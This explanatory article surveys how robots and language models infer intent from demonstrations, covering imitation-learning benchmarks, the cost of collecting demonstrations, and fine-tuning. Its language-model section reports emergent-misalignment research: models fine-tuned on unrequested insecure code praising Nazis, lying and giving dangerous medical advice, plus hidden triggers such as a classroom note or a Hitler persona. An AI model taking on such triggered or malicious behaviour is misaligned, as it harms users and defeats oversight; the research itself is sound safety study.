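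Researchers tested IDIL, which infers the demonstrator's intent, on a simulated task in which an agent visits five landmarks in any order. Two demonstrators in the same spot may move in opposite directions, which a method that ignores intent can't account for. The demonstrators scored 40 on average, behavioral cloning scored −6, and IDIL scored 28. In another task, people moved boxes to a truck with a computer partner. After the researchers labeled the intents in a fifth of the training recordings, IDIL identified the person's current intent 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. But a method that ignores intent scored just as well at moving the boxes, so a good score doesn't show that a learner has inferred the person's intent. IDIL also needs a complete list of possible intents in advance.

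Neither kind of model helps when the person knows something that the recording leaves out. Suppose there is a red mug and a blue mug, and one is dirty inside, where the camera can't see. The person always takes the clean one, which is red half the time. A noisily rational learner that sees only the colors will conclude that the person doesn't care which mug they use, and more recordings will make it more certain. A method like IDIL could discover the two intents "red" and "blue", but not how to choose between them. The robot would then serve coffee in a dirty mug half the time.

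### When the person is teaching

People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them than when they are simply doing a task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of a teacher who considers what an observer would infer from each possible demonstration and favors those that point to the right goal. In two experiments, people who were teaching changed their behavior in the ways the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also learned more from their demonstrations, although it does not assume the demonstrator is teaching.

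*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as a game in which the person and the robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

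| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. Someone teaching the robot should make one of each item, which is slightly worse but shows that the two items are worth almost the same. So the best demonstration isn't always the best way to do the task, and a learner that assumes the person is simply maximizing reward is using the wrong model.

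*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested teaching with two simulated robots. Three blocks lie on a table, with green and red close together and blue further away. The goal is to have blue next to green. Moving blue to green achieves this, but it also puts blue next to red, so an observer can't tell which pairing was intended. A good teacher moves green to blue instead.

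Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained an ordinary teacher to reach 35 such goals, and a second teacher that also earned a reward whenever it correctly inferred the goal from its own movements. When two goals could be confused, 64 percent of the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 9 percent of the second teacher's. They gave some learners the same extra reward, which made those learners' own movements easier to interpret too. Each learner interpreted a demonstration by working out which goal would make it act that way itself. The table shows the results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

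| Teacher | Learner | Infers the goal (%) | Can reach the goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 30.9 | 50.2 |
| Clear | Ordinary | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary | Trained to be clear | 61.3 | 84.8 |
| Clear | Trained to be clear | 69.2 | 89.4 |

Changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, which is useful because engineers control the learner. The differences were much smaller with 1,000 demonstrations per goal. No human took part, and even the smaller setting used 3,500 demonstrations in total. The teacher also told the learner each time whether it had guessed the goal correctly.

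The learners in this experiment didn't assume that anyone was teaching them. A learner that assumes it is being taught can draw stronger conclusions. If it sees blue move across to the other two blocks, it can reason that a teacher who wanted blue next to green would have moved green, and one who wanted blue next to red would have moved red. It then concludes that the goal must be to have all three together. This is correct if the person is a careful teacher. But if the person just wanted blue next to green and moved blue because that was the obvious way to do it, the learner will be confident of the wrong goal, whereas a learner that didn't assume it was being taught would have remained unsure.

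Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared these two errors and proved that taking people literally is the safer choice. A literal learner already responds as well as possible to someone who is just doing the task. If the person is teaching instead, they choose actions that work well with that learner, so the result is at least as good. A learner that expects teaching has no such guarantee when the person isn't teaching. Data from human participants supported the result and showed that the teaching assumption was sensitive to errors about how people teach.

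## Can a robot infer the purpose of a task from one video or a few examples?

People can work out a goal that they have never seen anyone reach. In a 1995 study by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object. Many of the children then did what the adult had been trying to do, whereas a robot trained by behavioral cloning to copy the adult's actions would have reproduced the failure.

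A robot that could infer the purpose of a task from one video could watch someone make coffee and then make coffee in a different kitchen. Current robots can often use a video to carry out a task they have practiced, but they usually fail when it shows a task they haven't practiced.

### The demonstration as an input

An ordinary behavioral clone needs more training for each new task, because what it knows about the task is in its network weights. The alternative is to give the policy a demonstration D as an extra input, alongside the current observation *o*:

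π(a | o, D)

The same network should do a different task when given a different demonstration, without retraining. Duan and colleagues called this one-shot imitation learning in 2017. Researchers call newer versions in-context learning, a term taken from language models, which pick up a task from examples in their prompt.

The policy first has to learn how to use a demonstration, which takes training on many tasks. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *ICLR*) group robot recordings by task and join several recordings of the same task into one long sequence. The first few serve as examples, and the policy learns to predict the robot's actions in the rest. At test time, a person steers the robot through a new task one or more times. Those recordings start a new sequence, and the policy continues it. Replaying the person's movements wouldn't work because the objects are now in different places.

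Nguyen and colleagues set up every real training scene so that several tasks were possible, to keep the network from ignoring the examples the way some policies ignore their instructions.

The method also adds a path to each recording. At every moment, a program marks five points in the camera image to show where the gripper will be between then and the end of the task. The network is given these paths in the examples and predicts its own path before its actions. The start of a reach may fit several goals, but a path that ends in the red box rules out most of them.

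They tested the method on a real arm with 12 tasks that weren't in the training data, running each task ten times. The table shows average scores in percent, with half credit for picking up the right object but not placing it.

| Method | Poking an object | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| No paths (ICRT, an earlier method) | 48.3 | 22.5 |
| Robot predicts paths, but the examples have none | 51.7 | 40.8 |
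| Paths in both (ICLR) | 71.7 | 60.0 |

The predicted paths also help show whether the robot mistook the goal or carried out the task badly. Nguyen and colleagues found that the path led to the wrong object or container in 8 of 20 failed attempts to put a tomato in a gray bowl, and to the wrong toy in 9 of 20 failed attempts to poke a toy hippo. In the other failures, the robot had the right target but fumbled. Extra examples didn't clearly help. On the tomato task, the score was between 55 and 65 percent with one example, 70 percent with two and 65 percent with three. The method also can't learn from a video of a person, because its examples must include the robot's own actions.

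### Moved on purpose, or moved out of the way?

A video of a person shows everything the person changed, including changes that weren't part of their goal. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which someone moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers put away, or the box may have been blocking the bowl. The final scene and the list of actions are the same in both cases.

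Huang and colleagues look for the answer in the movement itself. Their program tracks the position of each object and splits the video into moves of one object at a time. It then considers two explanations for each move: the person wanted the object in its new place, or the person wanted it out of the way of a later move. It scores each explanation by how direct the movement was:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−(path taken + shortest path left to the goal − shortest path from the start to the goal))

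Suppose the box has to move 3 units to clear the way for the bowl, and the storage area begins 2 units away. The person moves the box 3 units, which is just enough to clear the way but 1 unit more than needed to reach storage. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, clearing the way is now *e* times as likely as storing the box, so its probability is 0.73. If the storage area is instead 6 units away and the person carries the box there, the distance is just enough to reach storage but 3 units more than needed to clear the way, so the probability of storing the box is 0.95.

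When a move achieves both goals, the length of the actual path cancels out of this comparison, so the program favors the goal that required the longer trip. It would therefore get the first case wrong if the person wanted the crackers put away.

To test the program, Huang and colleagues filmed 96 demonstrations in a mock kitchen. In each one, someone moved an object that was in the way and then cooked soup or canned meat. Sometimes the object's new place was part of the goal. The program recovered the exact goal 47 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best competing method and 29 percent for a version of the program that didn't account for whether an object was in the way. Treating everything true in the last frame as the goal never gave the exact goal.

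A robot can apply a goal it inferred from a video to a different kitchen. After one video in which the person moved a sugar box, a real robot cooked the canned meat and left the sugar box alone, because the box wasn't in the way. But the program needs a list of possible goals and a description of what each action does, and it assumes that the person is trying to make the goal clear. Even with all this, it got more than half of the goals wrong.

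### When one view calls for two actions

A robot that knows the task can still lose track of which step it has reached. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot holding a slice of bread above a table with a skillet and a plate. The robot should put the bread in the skillet if it still needs cooking and return it to the plate if it is already cooked. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the camera image is almost the same. A policy that plans a short run of actions from the current image alone may start toward the skillet, plan again, and turn toward the plate.

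Lian and colleagues use "short-horizon intent" to mean the step the robot is in the middle of, not the purpose of the whole task. Their model infers this step from recent camera images, which a separate network summarizes. The policy combines the summary with the current image and the instruction.

AliasBench is a set of 12 simulated tasks with ambiguous moments, when similar-looking images can call for different next steps. When each image from these moments was matched with the five that looked most like it, about half of the matches called for a different next step. A policy that saw only the current image succeeded in 9.0 percent of trials, compared with 45.8 percent for IntentVLA. Adding the last four images raised the simpler policy's success rate to only 10.4 percent, but adding four images spread over the last 16 raised it to 28.1 percent, so the robot apparently has to look back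 far enough to see what it was doing.

Earlier images can also make a policy worse, as they did for the clones that copied their own last action. In another simulated benchmark, IntentVLA succeeded at putting a spoon on a towel 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent for the single-image policy. Lian and colleagues suggest that the current image was already enough for this task, and that the history drew attention away from the thin spoon. When a real robot had to put four snacks into a bag, IntentVLA bagged 1.86 per run on average, compared with 1.20 for the single-image policy. IntentVLA bagged all four in only 3 of 50 runs.

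### Four levels of imitation

The most systematic test of whether robots can infer a purpose from video comes from Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*. The robot gets a video of a person doing a task, and must then do the task in its own scene. There are four levels, and at each one less of the demonstration can be copied directly. For someone pouring from a teapot into a cup, they look like this:

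| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same teapot and cup in the same places | The movement |
| L1 | The cup is on the other side of the table | The final state of the same objects |
| L2 | A glass teapot and a mug with a handle | The task of pouring tea |
| L3 | A water tap instead of a teapot | The purpose, a full cup |

The robot isn't told which level it is on, so, like a person, it has to work out from the video and the scene how much of the demonstration still applies.

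For training, the researchers collected more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings, about half with a real two-armed robot and half in simulation. The pairs cover more than 50 tasks in settings such as homes, restaurants and laboratories. One human video can be used for all four levels of a task, because only the robot's scene changes between levels.

The researchers compared nine models in three groups. Four were vision-language-action models, which can't take a video as input, so they received a detailed written description of it instead. Two, XSkill and UniSkill, learn a common representation of skills from human and robot videos. The other three were smaller policies, each tested with three different image or video encoders, which brought the total to 15 variants. All 15 ran in simulation, and four representative ones also ran on the real robot. Volunteers judged the real-robot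 results without knowing the model or the level.

### What happened on new tasks

On five tasks from the training set, the best variant succeeded 81 percent of the time in simulation. The researchers then ran a zero-shot test, giving the models videos of five new tasks with no further training. The best result was 13 percent in simulation, while XSkill reached 29 percent on the real robot. The abstract's statement that every model fell below 13 percent on unseen tasks applies only to the simulation.

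Watching the video seems to have helped on the real robot. As the number of training tasks rose from 15 to 45, XSkill's zero-shot success rate rose from 24 to 33 percent, and the two other video-based models also improved. π0.5, which received only the description, stayed at about 4 percent. Poor descriptions probably don't explain its low score, since replacing the machine-assisted descriptions with purely human ones hardly changed π0.5's results on familiar tasks in simulation.

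The models did better after further training on ten demonstrations of each new task. The table shows their success rates on the real robot in this setting.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| XSkill | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| ACT | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

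Zhou, Cai and colleagues conclude that the decisive barrier is using a different kind of object for the same purpose. XSkill, the best model, supports this. It coped with moved objects and with new objects of the same kind, but lost almost half of its success at L3, the last level. However, XSkill alone accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in the average from L2 to L3, and ACT didn't drop at all. On the real robot, the average for familiar tasks also fell at L3, from 0.54 to 0.39, but in the zero-shot test L3 was no harder than the other levels.

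The simulation doesn't show the same pattern either, since L2 was the hardest level and success recovered at L3. The researchers say this is because the simulated L2 scenes also switched which arm had to do the task, and because the robot could often handle the substitute objects at L3 with much the same movements as before.

Each task had only one substitution per level, so the L3 results for the new tasks depend on five particular replacements. A replacement can also be harder to grip or lift, so it tests skill as well as whether the robot inferred the intent. When the task was to put a remote control in a box, robots at L3 often grasped the remote but put it in the wrong place, didn't lift it high enough, or let go before reaching the substitute container. Putting it in the wrong place might be a failure to infer the intent, but the other two errors look like failures of skill.

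The researchers also froze the parts of the models that interpret images, video and text, and trained mainly the parts that produce actions. This kept the cost down and made the models easier to compare. In early trials, training the frozen parts as well improved the groups by similar amounts, so the ranking may not depend on freezing, but fully trained models might score higher.

The researchers checked whether the models used the demonstration by replacing it with one from an unrelated task and leaving the scene unchanged. In simulation, success at the original task fell from 67 percent to zero for Diffusion Policy, but only from 81 to 30 percent for ACT. So ACT could often infer the task from the scene, even without a relevant demonstration.

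### Higher scores on the same benchmark

In *RoboDemo*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (November 2026) reported an average of 90.7 percent on the benchmark's familiar tasks in simulation, ten points above the best earlier model. Their policy has two memories. It fills the first from the demonstration video before it starts and then leaves it unchanged. It updates the second after every step with what the robot has seen and done. The policy consults the demonstration first and then adjusts for the robot's progress, so if the robot drops a spoon, the policy can take that into account and still follow the plan.

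Most of the improvement came from tracking progress. After training on 15 tasks, the model succeeded on the familiar tasks 62.0 percent of the time with neither memory, 71.5 percent with only the demonstration memory, and 89.5 percent with both. When Ma and colleagues replaced the human videos with robot videos of similar episodes from the training data, it succeeded 90.0 percent of the time. A robot can therefore score highly on familiar tasks without understanding a person's purpose, and may only need a reminder of a task it has practiced.

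After training on 45 tasks, RoboDemo succeeded in 23 of 200 trials (11.5 percent) on the five new tasks, and 19 of those successes came from folding a box. After training on 15 tasks, it never succeeded. An older combination from the original study scored 17.5 percent. The best result in Ma and colleagues' comparison was 22.0 percent, from *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model developed for new tasks. Most of its successes also came from folding the box, which it did in 80 percent of attempts.

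### Training a robot to follow human videos

Zero-WAM uses a human video of a task to predict a short video of the robot doing it, then infers which actions would produce that robot video. Training it requires matching human and robot recordings of many tasks. Human videos are easier to get than robot demonstrations, but matched pairs are scarce, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used image and video generators to make a human version of each recording in existing robot data, often with a different background, camera angle or set of objects. This produced 74,200 pairs covering about 8,600 tasks.

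They also had to stop the model from predicting the next movement from the robot's recent images alone, without using the human video. During training, they therefore added small networks that predict several later stages of the task from the model's internal features. These networks don't receive the human video as input, so they predict well only if the model's features contain what the video shows about the rest of the task.

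On seven new tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, Zero-WAM succeeded 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for a leading model given written instructions. Differences in earlier training explain only part of this gap. Without any robot pretraining, the version given human videos still reached 36.4 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for a similar model given written instructions. The success rate for stacking three blocks was only 9 percent. The test videos were computer-generated, so this experiment doesn't show how well the model follows footage of real people.

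On a real robot, the advantage depended on the task. In 30 trials per task, Zero-WAM placed an object in a container 16 times and the model with written instructions 13 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The counts were 10 and 3 when the robot had to move three objects in the order shown, and 5 and 0 when it had to insert two table legs into particular holes. Both models had already trained on demonstrations of each kind of task, so only the objects, the order or the holes were new.

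## What do language models infer from example answers?

For a language model, a demonstration is a piece of text, usually a question and an example answer. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing (pretraining), then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The examples show how someone answered certain questions, but not what the answers were meant to teach.

### Cloning an author

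A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning minimizes the same loss that trains a robot to copy actions, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls the method closely related to behavioral cloning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), fine-tuning teaches the form of a good answer well, but not why the expert's answer was good or what to do when no example fits.

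Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on a few thousand friendly replies to customers whose parcels are late. The model could learn to apologize for late parcels, to write short, warm messages about anything, or to answer as a patient clerk would. Any of these lessons would make the example replies more likely, and the differences would show only when someone asks about something else.

Models often learn a broader pattern than the examples establish. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to school math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered ordinary chat questions in the same style, although nothing in the examples showed that it applied outside math.

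### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more troubling case in *Emergent Misalignment*. Their data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Each example answer contained code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention.

After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

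The often-quoted 20 percent rate of harmful answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in their tests.

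The second control matters most for understanding intent. If the model had learned only to produce a certain kind of code, both sets of insecure answers should have had the same effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated reason explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

The odds used earlier for the cup and the bowl illustrate this. Suppose an honest assistant would put an unrequested security hole in 1 answer out of 100, and a malicious one in 50. A single such answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If a teacher asks for the hole, both assistants might supply it 90 times out of 100, and the odds stay the same. Fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds, but if a model can already imitate both kinds of assistant, becoming more like the malicious one lowers its loss when the hole was unrequested and not when the teacher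 asked for it.

Giordani looked for this difference in the training signal by computing each example's gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's weights. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, but those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were identical. Giordani subtracted an average gradient before comparing, which can make two groups look more opposed than they are. The experiment shows that the request changes what the model learns from an answer, but not that purpose alone is responsible, because the requests also differed in wording.

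### A stated purpose can hide the problem

Training on the educational control data can still produce misaligned answers, depending on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on these data and asked the usual test questions. Almost none of the answers were misaligned, but when they added a note to each question about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent were. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

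GPT-4.1 seems to have learned some of the bad behavior and tied it to classroom requests, because mentioning a class brought out harmful answers about other subjects. That shouldn't have happened if the stated purpose had made the examples entirely innocent. The apparent purpose still affected how the model generalized, but partly by changing when the behavior appeared.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as Python strings. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered a bored user on a road trip normally, but 8.7 percent of its answers were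 misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### A character from pretraining

Insecure code and praise for Nazis have little in common, except that the same sort of person might produce both. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They selected the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behavior changed.

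Ten features had the strongest effect. The top one was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that making a bad one more active raises the probability of both the bad example answers and the rest of that character's behavior.

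Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in previously safe models. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue more broadly that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

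These experiments show that the features influence behavior. It is less certain that each feature represents a character, since researchers name the features by reading the texts that activate them. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire, and Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad advice activate different combinations of features. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

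An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that even harmless examples can make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned to some degree. Popular tastes had no such effect. Learning to do harm wouldn't explain this result, since the examples weren't harmful, but a shift away from the usual assistant character might.

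Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the earlier training that made the model safe. In one example, the fine-tuned model and the original pretrained model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the safety-trained model assigned it a much lower one. Wang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this account. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal one. However, OpenAI had trained that version to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could still have eroded that training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open because the evidence for each account comes from different models and data.

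### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models and scored more than a million answers. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o again showed the effect. Only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

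Misalignment depends on the training data as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but had a misalignment rate of about 42 percent after training on medical data. A low rate with one dataset therefore doesn't mean a model is immune.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. From the same examples, the models learned most of the coding task first and became broadly misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the progress on the task. In the other two, stopping early enough to avoid it kept 75 and 87 percent.

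The change is also easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 helpful conversations, models still gave misaligned answers about 0.4 percent of the time when the question contained a cue from the original training.

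### Explaining the behavior away

If a stated reason changes what a model learns from an answer, developers can add one. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. During training, they put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each example, and they leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In the math experiment, every example included the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". The resulting model answered chat questions in English, often still in capitals. For the insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated the broad misalignment in GPT-4.1, and it also worked for the unpopular tastes. The model still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so the method had separated the narrow behavior from the malicious character.

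Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the answer less surprising. The way the loss is calculated supports this. For each token in an example answer, training raises the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in every context.

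To test the idea, researchers invented an association by training a small model to answer in Spanish whenever its instructions named it Bob. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although the phrase doesn't mention the language. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well. Instructions that described the model's job but not the trait had no effect on misalignment from insecure code.

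Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their four tests involved a misleading cue like the bowl beside the cup. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using examples in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Adding an instruction during training that described the pattern in the training examples recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

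Inoculation has several weaknesses. The developer has to know the unwanted behavior in advance, just as the engineer had to know which cue to remove from a robot's vision. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. In a test on models that agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out the behavior more strongly before training usually inoculated better, which helps developers choose one. But inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

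An inoculated model can also retain the behavior and show it when a trigger appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues studied a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to such questions. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave that name at most 1 percent of the time. When the researchers added the same instruction back to the prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent. In some models, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behavior.

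Repeating the training instruction led to fewer misaligned answers when a model had been trained on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the examples and 21.6 percent when another model had. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) introduced the marker for bad behavior at an earlier stage of training and used an invented word for it, but cues such as "sandbox" and "simulation" still raised misalignment.

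### Facts the model doesn't know

People often write example answers with a reference book at hand. If an answer contains a fact that the model never learned, the model is in the position of the robot that couldn't see inside the mugs. The model could learn that fact from the example, or it could learn to answer confidently even when it lacks the information.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory, varying the share of examples that contained facts new to the models. The models learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their false answers about other things increased linearly.

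This fits the idea that the model learns to guess, but it may also be repeating names it has just learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) discusses evidence for both explanations. In one study, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar questions in their training examples had been answered. That supports the guessing account and suggests that examples saying "I don't know" would teach a better habit. In another study, learning a new fact made the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. This would lead a model to repeat newly learned names, whereas a guesser would make up plausible new ones. Both could happen at once. The paper also notes that earlier work mostly used questions answered from memory and mixed different kinds of knowledge, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

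Since models learn the new facts late, stopping training early should limit the damage. Developers can also train only on examples the model can already answer. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which this gave better accuracy on test questions than training on all the data.

### One person's taste

Sometimes the examples are meant to teach the model about their author. Someone who wants a model to write emails in their style could give it a few they have already written, but ordinary fine-tuning needs far more examples than most people would collect.

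Shaikh and colleagues developed DITTO for this purpose in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024). It assumes the author prefers their own text to anything the model writes for the same request. The model writes its own versions, and the program pairs each with the author's text. Training then makes the model favor the author's text, and the process repeats with the improved model's attempts. A handful of examples can therefore produce many comparisons.

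Shaikh and colleagues gave DITTO seven examples per author in the full tests, and also measured how often judges preferred its writing when it had fewer examples. With the result for one example set to zero, the score was 5 percent with two examples, 11.9 percent with three and 15.4 percent with all seven, so most of the gain came from the second and third examples.

DITTO's assumption can be wrong, since a person may well prefer a model's draft to an email they wrote in a hurry. The examples can also share more than a style. Seven emails to the same client share a reader and a subject, and comparing them with the model's drafts doesn't show which shared features the person would want in a letter to a friend.

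*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a related method to larger sets of examples. The method infers a reward from the example answers and trains the model on whole sequences instead of one token at a time. It kept the model's answers more varied than ordinary fine-tuning did, without lowering task performance. It can also work from a fixed set of examples, without having the model write new answers during training.

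## How much work does it take to specify a task by demonstration?

Someone who gives a language model seven of their old emails as demonstrations has already written them, but robot demonstrations rarely exist beforehand. Someone has to set up the equipment, perform the task many times, put everything back after each attempt and discard the failed attempts. Most of this work has to be repeated for each new task.

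### Where the time goes

*Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the working hours behind 600 demonstrations of five tasks, such as putting a pen in a holder and wiping a whiteboard. Two operators each worked four eight-hour days, for a total of 64 person-hours including preparation, resets and breaks. That is 6.4 minutes of work per demonstration. The recordings total 24 hours, or 2.4 minutes per demonstration.

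The gap between recording time and working time can be much wider. In *DUET* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2026), two people in virtual-reality headsets each steered one robot. In one task, one robot brings a trash bag to a table and the other sweeps a bottle and a box of fruit into it. A recording lasts 30 seconds, but each successful one took 322 seconds, counting failed attempts and resets. With two operators, that is nearly 11 minutes of labor, even with the team's most experienced operator and sometimes a helper to reset the scene.

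The time also depends heavily on the task. In *RoboPaint*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how long trained operators needed to collect 100 successful demonstrations by teleoperation, and how long they needed using their own hands in sensor gloves. An attempt didn't count if the operator dropped an object or had to start over.

| Task | Teleoperation | Own hands |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 1 h 30 min | 35 min |
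| Open a box | 2 h | 30 min |
| Push a block | 2 h | 30 min |
| Bag fruit | 10 h | 2 h 20 min |
| Clear a table | 12 h | 2 h 30 min |
| Fold clothes | 16 h | 3 h |

By teleoperation, one demonstration of folding clothes took almost ten minutes, about eleven times as long as picking up an object.

A household buys the robot and its control device only once, and a camera calibration lasts until someone moves the camera. But every task needs its own demonstrations, resets, and computing time to retrain the policy. Zheng and colleagues used eight data-center processors for the retraining. The robot also can't do anything else while someone is teleoperating it.

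### A household's bill

Suppose someone gives a robot 100 demonstrations of each of ten household tasks. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) needed two people for each teleoperation session and collected 38 demonstrations per person-hour. At that rate, the 1,000 demonstrations would take about 26 person-hours. At Zheng and colleagues' 6.4 minutes each, they would take about 107 hours, more than two and a half working weeks.

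Most housework would probably take more work to demonstrate than the lower figure suggests. That figure comes from recordings, each about 22 seconds long, of a robot picking up single objects and putting them in a container. Ten tasks with the same mix of difficulty as Fan and colleagues' six would take about 73 hours. These operators were also trained, and an untrained user would probably work more slowly and give less useful demonstrations.

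A person who teaches a robot a task with one set of household objects may have to give more demonstrations after replacing any of them. In *Real2Sem2Real*, Strong, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to put a mug on a coffee machine and tested it with seven mugs and seven machines. After 150 teleoperated demonstrations with a single mug and a single machine, it succeeded only 10 to 12 percent of the time. When they spread the same number of demonstrations over four mugs and four machines, it succeeded 62 percent of the time.

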